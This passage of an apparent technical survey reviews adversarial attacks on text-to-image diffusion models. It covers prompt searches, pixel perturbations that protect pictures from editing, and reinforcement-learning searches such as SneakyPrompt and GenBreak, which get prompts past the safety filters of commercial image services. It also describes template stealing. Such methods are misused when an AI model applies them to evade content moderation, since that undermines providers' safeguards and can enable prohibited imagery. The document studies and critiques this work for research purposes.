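*CAHS-Attack* (2025), which searches for prompts without using gradients, attributes most of Stable Diffusion's fragility to its CLIP text encoder. SAGE's results partly support this. Prompts that depend on the relation between a noun and a verb failed 90% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 27% of the time on DeepFloyd, which uses T5 as its text encoder. For prompts with unusual actions, the failure rates were much closer, at 66% and 50%. The two models also have different denoisers, so the encoder may not explain all of either gap.

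SAGE can also target a particular object by adding a cross-entropy term for the wanted category and the CLIP similarity between the picture and a phrase that names the object. This way, Liu and colleagues found an embedding that turned "A photo of a cat" into a picture of a car. The altered prompt was still closer in CLIP similarity to "A photo of a cat" (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546), so a search that compared only text vectors would have ranked it as a poor way to get a car. But the embedding doesn't correspond to any real token, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

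### Adding words to get a chosen object

Zhang, Wang and Liu wanted prompts that anyone could type. They start with a sentence about one object and try to make the model draw another, such as a toucan or a pizza, without using any word related to it. Because the attack assumes access only to the text encoder, the search can't follow the classifier's gradient. It matches the prompt to reference pictures of the wanted object instead, by minimizing this loss:

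$$L_{match} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\big(1 - \cos(f_u, f_{p'})\big)$$

Here $f_{p'}$ is the text vector of the candidate prompt, and each $f_u$ is the vector that CLIP's image encoder gives for one of $U$ reference pictures (ten in the experiments). If a prompt's cosine similarities to two toucan pictures are 0.3 and 0.2, its loss is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. As in P4D, the search computes the gradient at real tokens and applies it to a continuous copy of the prompt. It can't use non-English tokens or tokens from the ten words closest in meaning to the target.

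Changing a painting style is more delicate, because the original object has to survive. To protect a dalmatian, say, the attacker swaps it for other objects in the prompt and finds the positions in the text vector that describe it, much as QF-Attack does. The loss then gets a second term:

$$L_{mse} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert m \odot (f_p - f_{p'}) \big\rVert_2^2$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, $f_p$ is the original prompt's vector, and $d$ is its length. The search therefore incurs a penalty for changing the part of the vector that describes the dalmatian.

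The tests used 100 prompts, ten target objects and Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten pictures for each pair of prompt and target. In one version, the attack replaced every word type except nouns, and in the other it added five tokens at the end. Each cell gives the share of pairs where at least one of the ten pictures showed the target, followed by the share of all pictures that did. (The paper's definition of the first measure is unclear, but this reading fits the numbers.)

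| Attack | Replacing words | Adding five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ATM | 2.2% / 0.5% | 4.8% / 0.8% |
| RIATIG | 4.6% / 1.3% | 2.9% / 0.8% |
| Zhang, Wang and Liu | 44.8% / 25.7% | 35.1% / 17.9% |

Unchanged prompts produced the target in 0.1% of pictures. ATM is a weak baseline here because it was designed to remove an object, not to produce a particular one. RIATIG is the fairer comparison, and it did only slightly better.

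The added words weren't always as unrelated to the target as they were meant to be. One successful prompt for a cockerel contained the Spanish word for chicken, and one for a tractor contained part of a tractor maker's name. The word filter excluded only ten neighbours of each target, so at least some successes came from gaps in the filter. When CLIP's text encoder assigned the new prompt to the target category, the attack worked 67% of the time on average, compared with 22% for all prompts.

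Style attacks were less successful. With replaced words, at least one of ten pictures had the intended style in 29.8% of cases, compared with 17.5% for unchanged prompts. Dropping the term that protects the object raised the rate to 54.5%, but reduced the share of pictures in which the classifier still recognized the original object from 86% to 68%.

### Pictures that fool only the classifier

Image classifiers also have adversarial examples. A search that tries to lower the "cat" score can find either a picture without a cat or a picture with a clearly visible cat that the classifier misses, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

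Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting successes twice, once with their classifiers and once with human raters. As well as adding words or a free embedding to the prompt, they kept the prompt fixed and searched for starting noise that makes the model fail. To get a usable gradient there, SAGE mixes a little of the change to the noise into a later denoising step, and removes this shortcut before it generates the final picture. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1:

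| What the search changes | Method | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Projected gradient descent | 64.3% | 12.5% |
| Starting noise | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% |
| One free embedding | SAGE | 100% | 87.5% |
| Added words | Greedy search | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| Added words | SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |

When people checked the pictures, they rejected about four in five of the successes found with ordinary projected gradient descent. False successes were least common when the search added words, perhaps because a search that can choose only a few words is unlikely to produce the fine pixel patterns that fool a classifier. A search over starting noise, by contrast, can adjust each of thousands of numbers.

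SAGE reduces the problem by using several classifiers at once: a vision transformer, an object detector, and a model trained to cope with corrupted pictures. Together, these still missed cats in unusual styles. Liu and colleagues therefore added a classifier they had trained only on object outlines, so that it couldn't rely on texture. In 40 searches over starting noise, this raised the share of failures that people confirmed from 32.5% to 77.5%.

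Even when the search minimizes the sum of several classifiers' scores, it can lower that sum by fooling only some of them. If four classifiers each give the cat a score of 0.9, the search can halve the total by driving two scores to zero while the other two classifiers still detect the cat. Robustly trained classifiers can also be fooled. When Liu and colleagues gave the search a target category, it found meaningless pictures that both a standard and a robust classifier labelled with high confidence. One was a white texture with black spots, which both classified as a dalmatian.

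Classifiers can also miss real failures. For the prompt "A photo of a cat drawing a flower", the model tends to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. The classifiers detected the cat, so they counted only 6% of the pictures as failures, while people counted 95%. Such misses can make the failure rate for added words higher when people judge the pictures than when classifiers do.

The human ratings look fairly reliable. Three people scored each picture from 1 to 5, and for 76% of the pictures their scores were no more than a point apart. But people can only check the results of a search, because they couldn't rate a picture at each of the hundreds of iterations it takes to build a prompt. A classifier has to rate those pictures instead.

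### One classifier as both guide and judge

If the same classifier guides a search and judges its results, the search can exploit the classifier's mistakes, and the evaluation will count them as successes. SAGE's automatic figures have this flaw, which is why its figures from human raters matter. UnlearnDiffAtk avoids it by using the denoising error to guide the search and a separate classifier to judge the pictures.

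The targeted attack falls in between. CLIP's image encoder guides the search and a CLIP classifier evaluates the pictures, so the two may make the same errors. However, the search never scores the pictures used in the evaluation, so it has less opportunity to exploit the classifier's errors. Zhang, Wang and Liu also report the Fréchet inception distance, which uses a different network to compare the attack's pictures with the reference pictures. When words were replaced, this distance was 81 for their attack and about 97 for both rival methods (lower is closer), so the improvement probably isn't just an artefact of CLIP.

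In DiffZOO's test on violent content, Dang and colleagues judged the pictures with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. They also name Q16 as an example of a detector that could guide DiffZOO's search, but they don't say which detector guided which test, so it is unclear whether Q16 also guided this one. They used Q16 to choose the test prompts as well, taking only those with a Q16 score above 90%.

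DiffZOO succeeded 93% of the time on average across six protected versions of Stable Diffusion. The three rival attacks, none of which used Q16 in its search, succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time. If Q16 did guide DiffZOO, then DiffZOO was the only one of the four attacks whose search used the same classifier that scored the results.

A simpler version, DiffZOO-Lite, reached 80% by swapping words at random with no guide, so most of DiffZOO's lead doesn't come from guidance. But even a random search scores higher if it can retry until the detector flags a picture. With the published settings, both versions check up to 48 prompts for each original (eight at the start and eight after each of five rounds) and stop at the first success. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, 48 independent attempts that all produce harmless pictures have a 62% chance of at least one false success.

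Repeated attempts can't fully explain the results, though. On the model protected with Forget-Me-Not, the unchanged prompts succeeded 2% of the time and DiffZOO-Lite 92%, well above that 62%, so the word swaps must have made the pictures more likely to trigger Q16. It is less certain that people would also call the pictures violent, because Dang and colleagues show examples but report no human ratings. They raised Q16's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.95 after finding too many false positives. A stricter threshold removes some false positives, but not those a search finds by aiming for a high Q16 score.

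The paper's test on sexual content used a different judge, NudeNet, and DiffZOO's lead over Ring-A-Bell was about 10 percentage points instead of 70. (The paper prints an average of 42.67% for Ring-A-Bell, but the six rates it lists average 48.67%.) If Q16 guided that search too, an independent judge would be expected to show a smaller lead, but the content also differs, so the two tests can't establish whether the change of judge explains the drop. The size of the larger lead is also uncertain, because for three of the six models, a second table in the paper lists Ring-A-Bell's success rate on violent content as exactly ten points lower than the first table does.

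A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of attempts, judge the final images with a detector that no attack had used, and have people rate a sample of them.

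## Perturbed images and the image encoder

An owner who perturbs a picture to prevent editing or imitation is the attacker, and a stranger's model is the victim. She controls the picture she publishes but not the prompt the stranger will later type.

The perturbation has to be faint enough to leave the picture usable. Salman and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the other experiments in this section use the same limit or a smaller one.

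In a latent diffusion model, the denoiser receives the latent of the uploaded picture, not its pixels. The picture's owner can therefore try to spoil the latent, the denoiser's predictions or the finished edit.

### The objectives in one notation

Write $x$ for the picture, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $\mathcal{E}$ for the image encoder and $\mathcal{G}$ for the whole editing process. The denoising error of the perturbed picture, which Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, write without a prompt, is

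$$L(\theta, x+\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert_2^2\big], \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The table uses $x_{tgt}$ for a target image and $S(x)$ for a copy of the painting that a style-transfer model has redrawn in another style. In the last row, $\theta'$ stands for the weights of a model that the owner has fine-tuned herself.

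| Method | Objective | Networks the owner needs | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | $\min_\delta \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{tgt})\rVert^2$ | Image encoder | Latent of a grey picture |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | $\min_\delta \lVert \mathcal{G}(x+\delta) - x_{tgt}\rVert^2$ | Whole model | A grey picture, compared with the finished edit |
| Glaze | $\min_\delta \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(S(x))\rVert^2$ | Image encoder, style-transfer model | Latent of the restyled painting |
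| Untargeted encoder attack | $\max_\delta \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x)\rVert^2$ | Image encoder | The picture's own latent |
| AdvDM | $\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta)$ | Image encoder, denoiser | Denoising error |
| Mist | $\max_\delta\ w\,L(\theta, x+\delta) - \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_{tgt})\rVert^2$ | Image encoder, denoiser | Denoising error and the latent of a target image |
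| Anti-DreamBooth | $\max_\delta L(\theta', x+\delta)$ | Whole model, and the means to fine-tune it | Denoising error of the fine-tuned model |

The two PhotoGuard attacks differ most in whether the edited image still follows the prompt. Salman and colleagues took a photograph of two men watching tennis and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to put them at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the edit no longer resembled the photograph, but the men in it still wore wedding suits, because the attack spoils only the information from the picture and the denoiser can still follow the text. After the diffusion attack, the edit neither resembled the photograph nor included the suits.

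They then made 60 edits and compared the results for perturbed and original pictures, using the same random seed for both. In the table, a higher Fréchet inception distance (FID) and a lower structural similarity mean the perturbation changed the edit more.

| Perturbation | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

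The encoder attack uses one small part of the model. Beyond the effect of random noise, it achieves 56% of the diffusion attack's effect as measured by FID and 68% as measured by structural similarity.

Glaze is instead meant to stop a model from learning a painter's style. Its target image keeps the painting's composition but changes the style, so a model fine-tuned on the perturbed painting should learn the wrong style.

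The untargeted encoder attack pushes a photograph's latent as far as it can from where it started, instead of toward the latent of a grey picture. Suppose the photograph's latent is (3, 1) and the grey picture's is (0, 0). One candidate perturbation moves the photograph's latent to (1, 1), and another moves it to (6, 1). The first is better for the targeted attack, because it ends 1.4 from the grey picture's latent instead of 6.1. The second is better for the untargeted attack, because it ends 3 from the original latent instead of 2. The untargeted search also needs a random start, because with no perturbation the distance and its gradient are both zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

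*MIRAGE* attributes this untargeted form to Salman and colleagues and tests it as PhotoGuard-VAE, but the encoder attack in their original paper is targeted. Results labeled "PhotoGuard" may therefore come from different objectives.

AdvDM changes a picture to raise the denoising error, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk changes a prompt to lower it. If the denoiser predicts the noise badly for the perturbed picture, edits of that picture should come out badly too. Mist adds a target for the picture's latent, so it attacks the encoder and the denoiser together.

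Fine-tuning changes the denoiser's weights, so a perturbation that raises the original denoiser's error may stop working once the denoiser has adapted to the perturbed pictures. Anti-DreamBooth, named after a method for teaching a model a particular person or dog from a few photographs, tries to allow for this by alternating between a little fine-tuning of a surrogate and a few updates to the perturbation. Fine-tuning the surrogate to completion after every change to the pixels would be ideal, but it would take far too long.

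### Memory for gradients through many steps

The backward pass uses each layer's intermediate results to compute a gradient, so the computer has to keep them in memory after the forward pass. The encoder attack stores these results for one pass through one network, while the diffusion attack has to store them for every denoising step, and guidance runs the denoiser twice per step.

If a pass through the encoder stores $a$ gigabytes and a pass through the denoiser stores $b$, a diffusion attack through $N$ steps needs roughly $a + 2Nb$ gigabytes, ignoring the decoder and the weights. With invented values of $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the encoder attack needs 3 GB, a diffusion attack through four steps needs 19 GB, and one through 100 steps needs 403 GB.

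Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on their largest graphics processor, a 40 GB A100, so their search followed the gradient through only a few denoising steps, although their edits used 100. The diffusion attack's results above therefore come from a shortened version of the objective. Software can also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, but this takes longer, and the search repeats the whole calculation 200 times.

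AdvDM avoids this problem because the formula for $z_t$ gives the noisy latent at any step directly. Each iteration can pick one step at random and run the denoiser once, which would take about 5 GB of memory in the example. The drawback is that the search never compares a finished edit with anything.

### Posterior collapse

An attack that doesn't use the denoiser can still do more than move an image's latent towards that of a grey picture. Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, use only the image encoder, which holds 3.39% of the model's parameters. They call this grey-box access, using the term in its broader sense.

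Stable Diffusion's image encoder is part of a variational autoencoder. For each number in the latent, it outputs the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the normal distribution from which the software draws that number. One part of the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the picture, and another pulls all the distributions towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the second part dominates, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every picture and the latent no longer carries information about the picture, a failure called posterior collapse.

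Guo and colleagues don't retrain the encoder. They search for a perturbation that causes the collapse for one picture, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL}(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{v} - 1 + \ln\frac{v}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the encoder's output and a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v$. With $v = 1$, one of the latent's $d$ numbers with mean 2 and variance 0.5 adds 2.10 to the loss. If the perturbation reduces that mean to 0.5, the number adds 0.22.

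Guo and colleagues set $v$ to 0.00000001 in their main experiments, so the term divided by $v$ dominates the loss. Minimizing the loss then amounts to shrinking every mean and variance towards zero, which is almost PhotoGuard's encoder attack with an all-zero latent as the target. The large factor $1/v$ doesn't change the steps, because projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each slope. Guo and colleagues argue that their loss guides the search better than a squared distance would, but the curves they compare use $v = 1$. The choice of target may explain more of their results than the form of the loss. Running PhotoGuard's squared distance with the all-zero target would separate the two explanations.

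They perturbed 1,000 photographs and edited them with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, using five prompts: an empty one, a caption of the picture, and requests for snow, sunset lighting and a watercolour style. Each attack ran for 40 iterations. The next table gives averages over the five prompts for version 1.5, calculated from their figures. SDS is a variant of AdvDM that saves computation by leaving out the gradient through the denoiser. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares them pixel by pixel. The arrows show whether higher or lower values mean more disruption of the edit.

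| Attack | LPIPS ↑ | PSNR ↓ | Structural similarity ↓ | FID ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.513 | 19.6 | 0.421 | 139 |
| SDS | 0.513 | 19.7 | 0.430 | 143 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.566 | 17.7 | 0.477 | 126 |
| Mist | 0.561 | 17.7 | 0.473 | 125 |
| Posterior collapse | 0.616 | 17.2 | 0.430 | 121 |

Posterior collapse disrupts edits the most by LPIPS and PSNR but the least by FID, where it beats the other attacks only for the snow prompt. The relative gap in FID is widest when the prompt is a caption of the original picture, at 69 against 89 to 99 for the others. This is probably because the caption supplies what the latent has lost. The prompt still guides the model, as it does under PhotoGuard's encoder attack, so the model can draw a new raccoon from the words "a raccoon dressed as lord". FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it doesn't penalize a raccoon that differs from the one in the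 photograph.

Whether this matters to an image's owner depends on what the owner wants to prevent. A generated image of a new raccoon doesn't harm the owner of the original image, but a convincing new portrait of a named person might.

Guo and colleagues also maximized the loss, by setting $v = 1$. This pushes the latent outside the range the denoiser was trained on. The edited picture then stays close to the original, with marks resembling a watermark, and the requested change often doesn't appear. For the snow prompt on version 1.5, the structural similarity between the original and edited photographs was 0.44 when they maximized the loss and 0.29 when they minimized it. An owner can therefore choose whether an edit ruins the picture or hardly changes it.

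The same choice affects the comparison of AdvDM with its reverse. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which lowering a loss of this kind gave better results than raising it. In Xue and Chen's tests, raising it worked better. Edits of unprotected pictures had an FID of 166. AdvDM increased this to 297, while the reversed version increased it only to 221.

### Sharing an encoder

Guo and colleagues computed all their perturbations with the encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their attack never uses the denoiser, so one would expect similar results on version 1.4, which has the same encoder but a differently trained denoiser. The results were almost identical, with LPIPS differing by at most 0.003 for any prompt.

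Transfer to a different encoder is a harder test. Guo and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 2.0's autoencoder as essentially a fine-tuned version of the earlier one, while SDXL's developers trained its autoencoder separately. On the first 100 photographs, posterior collapse was the best of the five attacks by every measure on both models. PhotoGuard and Mist did moderately well, while AdvDM and SDS did poorly.

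This ranking suggests that perturbations aimed at the encoder transfer better than those aimed at the denoiser. But the paper rescales every transfer score so that the strongest attack gets 1 and the weakest gets 0. The best and worst attacks would get those scores even if they raised LPIPS by only 0.05 and 0.01. The results therefore rank the attacks on SDXL but don't show whether the strongest one would protect a picture there.

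### Models without an encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, models without one should be harder to attack. Xue and Chen tested this on pixel-space models, which remove noise directly from the pixels. They attacked both latent and pixel-space models with AdvDM's objective, replacing the latent with the picture for the pixel-space models. The table gives the FID of edited pictures with and without a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 16.

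| Model | Works on | FID, original pictures | FID, perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latents | 44 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latents | 45 | 226 |
| DiT | Latents | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd, stage 1 | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd, stage 2 | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

Even a perturbation of up to 4 raised the FID for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 44 to 114, far more than a perturbation four times as large did for any pixel-space model. An attack that followed the gradient through the whole generation process also failed on pixel-space models. The fairest comparison is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, because both were trained on ImageNet. Their architectures differ (DiT is a transformer and Guided Diffusion is a U-Net), but Stable Diffusion is also a U-Net and was easy to attack.

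Xue and Chen attribute the gap to the encoder, which amplifies the perturbation. They cite measurements in which the latent changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. In a pixel-space model, the perturbation reaches the denoiser at its original size, mixed with the random noise that the denoiser has learned to handle.

A simplified calculation shows why amplification by the encoder could matter. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16 out of 255 is about 0.125. At a step where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the formula for $z_t$ multiplies both the picture and the noise by 0.71. This shrinks the perturbation to 0.09, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the encoder had first amplified the perturbation tenfold, it would be 0.89, which is larger than the noise's standard deviation.

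Xue and Chen's comparison of attacks on latent models supports the same conclusion. AdvDM, which raises only the denoising error, increased the FID of edits from 166 to 297. Mist, which adds the encoder term, increased it to 372, and PhotoGuard to 375. Guo and colleagues' comparison supports this less clearly, since attacks on the encoder were stronger by LPIPS but weaker by FID.

The title of Xue and Chen's paper overstates what these tests can establish. The attacks that failed were designed for latent models and carried over to pixel-space models. An attack designed for pixel-space models, such as one that disturbs the denoiser's internal features, might work better. *MIRAGE* lists several later protections that go beyond the encoder's output and target the attention layers or intermediate features of the denoiser, but these are also for latent models.

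Few people edit pictures with these pixel-space models, but the result still matters to owners, because someone who wants to edit a picture may choose a model that the perturbation doesn't affect.

### Processed pictures

Websites resize published pictures, people take screenshots of them, and those who want to edit a protected picture may deliberately process it first. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that such changes may make the perturbation ineffective.

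Two months later, *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) confirmed this for PhotoGuard's encoder attack. The perturbation did not survive ordinary JPEG compression, one of the most common changes made to pictures online. After compression, an edit of a protected photograph kept its original subject and showed the main features that the prompt asked for.

Xue and Chen report a more general failure. They processed pictures protected with AdvDM, Mist, PhotoGuard and several variants, and found that this removed all the protections. For AdvDM, the FID of edits fell from 297 to 161, slightly below the 166 for pictures that were never protected. They conclude that such perturbations can't provide real protection as long as pixel-space models resist attack.

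Guo and colleagues tested their attack, posterior collapse, after two milder kinds of processing. It still ranked first of the five attacks by every measure after one, but was only comparable with its rivals after the other until Guo and colleagues adapted the search to that processing. These rankings use the same rescaled scores as the transfer test, so they don't show how much protection remained. The adaptation also assumes that the owner knows in advance how her picture will be processed.

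### Unknown editors

Image owners know least about the commercial editors that people use most. In June 2026, *MIRAGE* tested earlier protections on three of these editors: OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. Its researchers computed the perturbations on FLUX.2 klein, a small open-weight editor. They submitted 148 pictures to each service and had a Gemini model judge whether each edit had failed. BlurGuard and TDAE are newer methods designed to transfer between models.

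| Protection | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard-VAE | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| MIRAGE | 100% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The examples in the paper show that the PhotoGuard and TDAE perturbations spoiled edits on the local Flux model, so the problem was that they transferred poorly to the services. Even the low rates may overstate how well the older methods work, because an editor sometimes ignores an instruction when the picture is unprotected too, and the main results don't include a failure rate for unprotected pictures. If the services fail on 5% of ordinary edits, such failures could account for all of PhotoGuard-VAE's rates for Gemini and Grok.

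The perturbations may have failed to transfer because the services use other encoders, use no encoder of this kind, or process pictures before editing them. Neither the results nor the developers' publications are enough to tell. Attacking the encoder is efficient only when the owner has the encoder the service uses or a closely related one.

MIRAGE's own perturbation targets the check that commercial services run on uploaded pictures to enforce their usage policies, not the generator. It is meant to make that check refuse a harmless picture by mistake. The perturbation is computed on surrogate models, which are public networks that compare pictures with one another or with text, plus an open moderation model. Using more surrogates improved transfer. With each pixel value changed by at most 8, Grok refused 52% of edits to 48 pictures of people when the perturbation was computed on four surrogates,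 and 75% when it was computed on eight.

Perturbation size mattered even more. On the same kind of pictures, Gemini's refusal rate rose from 17% at a perturbation limit of 4 to 75% at 8 and 100% at 16, where the changes can become visible.

This protection also has gaps. The services still refused at least 73% of edits after everyday processing, such as cropping by social media sites, but refusals fell to between 6% and 11% against someone with open models and some expertise. Some of the remaining edits failed in other ways, particularly on GPT-Image. The method does nothing against an editor with no policy check, such as an open model on a home computer. The researchers combined it with PhotoGuard's objective to cover one such model, but they show only examples. The success rate on Grok also fluctuated between early and mid-June, perhaps because of an unannounced update to the service.

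### The case for imperfect protection

Developers of these protections reply that they aim to make misuse harder, not impossible. Salman and colleagues point out that people could already manipulate photographs with Photoshop, and that diffusion models made it easier. A perturbation that forces someone to spend time or learn a new tool is still useful, even if a determined person can get past it. *MIRAGE* defends its results in the same way.

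The argument is reasonable for casual misuse, but it depends on how much harder the protection makes misuse. Compressing an image takes almost no effort, so a protection that fails after compression adds very little difficulty. The argument is stronger for a perturbation that survives everyday processing and fails only against someone with several models and the skill to use them. Even then, misuse may quickly become easier if one skilled person packages the method for everyone else.

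Salman and colleagues propose making perturbations that survive cropping, rotation and similar processing by including those changes in the search, as other researchers had already done. *MIRAGE* does this, which may partly explain why it holds up against them. However, this works only for changes the owner has thought of.

One proposal for protecting pictures against future models is for the company that develops an image model to offer a service that perturbs users' pictures against that model. The company would then train its next model to respond to the old perturbations in the same way, so that pictures already online stayed protected. Because the company would be attacking its own model with full white-box access, it would not need to rely on transfer from another model.

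This would solve the owner's biggest problem, but only for models whose developers take part, and anyone with the weights of such a model could try to fine-tune the response away. Without developers' cooperation, someone who wants to edit the picture may only need to wait for a newer model. Salman and colleagues cite a study of similar perturbations against facial recognition, in which waiting was often enough to defeat the perturbations. The owner can perturb her next picture against a newer model, but she can't update the copies that other people have already saved.

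## Searching from outputs alone

Without gradients from the victim model, an attacker has to search by trial and error, using the score of each returned image to choose the next prompt. Black-box attacks differ mainly in how the attacker makes that choice. Some train a policy by reinforcement learning, while others estimate a gradient from differences between scores.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible wording. The attacker draws a wording from the policy, submits it and converts the returned picture into a number called the reward. The attacker then updates the policy to make wordings with a high reward more likely.

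Write $\pi_\phi(p)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\phi$ gives to wording $p$, and $R(p)$ for the reward. The average reward is the sum of $\pi_\phi(p)\,R(p)$ over all wordings. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[(R(p)-b)\,\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_\phi(p)\big]$$

The only gradient on the right is of the policy's log-probability, which the attacker can compute because the policy runs on their machine. The victim model contributes only the number $R(p)$. The baseline $b$, typically an average of recent rewards, makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average.

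Suppose an auditor wants to know which ordinary rewordings of "a dog beside a bicycle" make a model leave out the bicycle. An object detector scores each picture for the dog and for the bicycle. The reward is the dog's score minus the bicycle's, so a picture with neither object gets zero. The policy starts with two candidate wordings and chooses each with equal probability.

| Wording | Dog | Bicycle | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
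|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 50% | 62% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 50% | 38% |

The policy stores one number for each wording, $s_A$ and $s_B$, both zero at first, and gives A the probability $e^{s_A}/(e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$. At equal probabilities, the slope of $\ln\pi(A)$ is +0.5 for $s_A$ and −0.5 for $s_B$, and the signs reverse for $\ln\pi(B)$. With a baseline of 0.25, wording A contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the slope for $s_A$, and wording B contributes −0.05 × −0.5, also 0.025. The average slope is therefore 0.025 for $s_A$ and −0.025 for $s_B$. A step size of 10 (large, to make the change visible) moves $s_A$ to 0.25 and $s_B$ to −0.25, which raises A's probability to 62%.

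The baseline matters more when the auditor updates the policy after every picture. If the first draw is B and there is no baseline, its reward of 0.20 is positive, so the same step size raises B's probability from 50% to 88%. With the baseline, the reward is below average, so B's probability falls to 38%.

Longer edits are harder to learn from. If the policy changes five words at once and the reward rises, all five changes become more likely, even if only one of them made the difference. Only further queries can show which one it was. Variation between random seeds makes this harder, because the reward can change even when the prompt doesn't.

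### Where the reward comes from

A hosted service returns a picture without a score, so the attacker needs an auxiliary model to compute the reward. In the example, the attacker could use any public object detector.

In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) test how well the safety filters of image services hold up against an automatic search. They assume that the attacker pays for each query and receives either a picture or a refusal, but can run a "shadow" text encoder on their own computer for free. A local CLIP model compares each returned picture with the meaning of the original prompt, and the search uses this similarity as its reward.

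For a harmless demonstration, Yang and colleagues added a filter to Stable Diffusion to block pictures of cats and dogs. Their attack, SneakyPrompt, got such pictures past the filter 99% of the time, with an average of 17 queries. It succeeded every time against Stable Diffusion's original filter and 57% of the time against DALL·E 2's.

SneakyPrompt's shadow encoder didn't need to match the victim's. Against Stable Diffusion's original filter, the search averaged 9.6 queries with the same encoder and 9.5 with a different one, though the matching encoder produced pictures somewhat closer to the intended content. Unlike QF-Attack, SneakyPrompt uses its local model to score pictures the victim has generated, and many image-text models can do that.

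Scoring more candidates locally can also save paid queries. In another version, the reward compares only text vectors, so most of the search happens offline. This version averaged 2.2 queries, but success fell from 100% to 96% and the images matched the intended content less closely.

### What the policy contributes

Yang and colleagues compared their policy with three simpler searches. Brute force also succeeded every time but took 1,094 queries on average. Greedy search averaged 189 queries and beam search, which keeps several candidates at once, averaged 405, but both sometimes failed.

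These figures don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because SneakyPrompt also stops as soon as it finds a picture that is similar enough. Yang and colleagues credit both the policy and this early stopping for the low query count. A search averages fewer than ten queries, so the policy has fewer than ten rewards to learn from on average. If one random candidate in ten were good enough, a random search that stopped at the first success would also need about ten queries, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

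A policy can learn more if the attacker trains it on many tasks beforehand. Zou (2025) did this for a different kind of attack in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models*. Some people sell prompt templates that let buyers change the subject of a picture while keeping a distinctive style. Zou's method, RLStealer, tries to reconstruct a template from its example pictures. The policy chooses among four ways of editing a description, a language model makes the edit, and DALL·E 3 draws the result.

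Zou trained the policy on 20 templates whose true wording was known. Part of the training reward was the similarity between the reconstructed and true templates, which an attacker can't compute for a new template without its true wording. The rest came from using the public encoder SigLIP to compare prompts and pictures with the examples. Zou reports that RLStealer cost less than 13% as much as existing methods.

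*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea by training a small language model to write test prompts for image services. The researchers trained it on an open surrogate with their own filter attached, and local classifiers supplied the rewards. For each task, the language model writes a group of prompts, and the training algorithm rates each prompt against the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline in the formula above. If wordings A and B formed a group, the average would be 0.25.

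The finished prompts were then tried on three commercial services, with one attempt each. In the content category that the services moderate most heavily, 70%, 30% and 47% of the prompts succeeded, compared with at most 22% for two rival methods. The classifiers that supplied the rewards also judged these images, so some of the counted successes may be classifier errors.

GenBreak needs more access for training than for testing. During training, Wang and colleagues had to score every picture, including those the filter would have withheld. They could do this on their own copy of an open model, but a commercial service returns no picture when it refuses a request. They therefore call the training grey-box and the tests on commercial services black-box.

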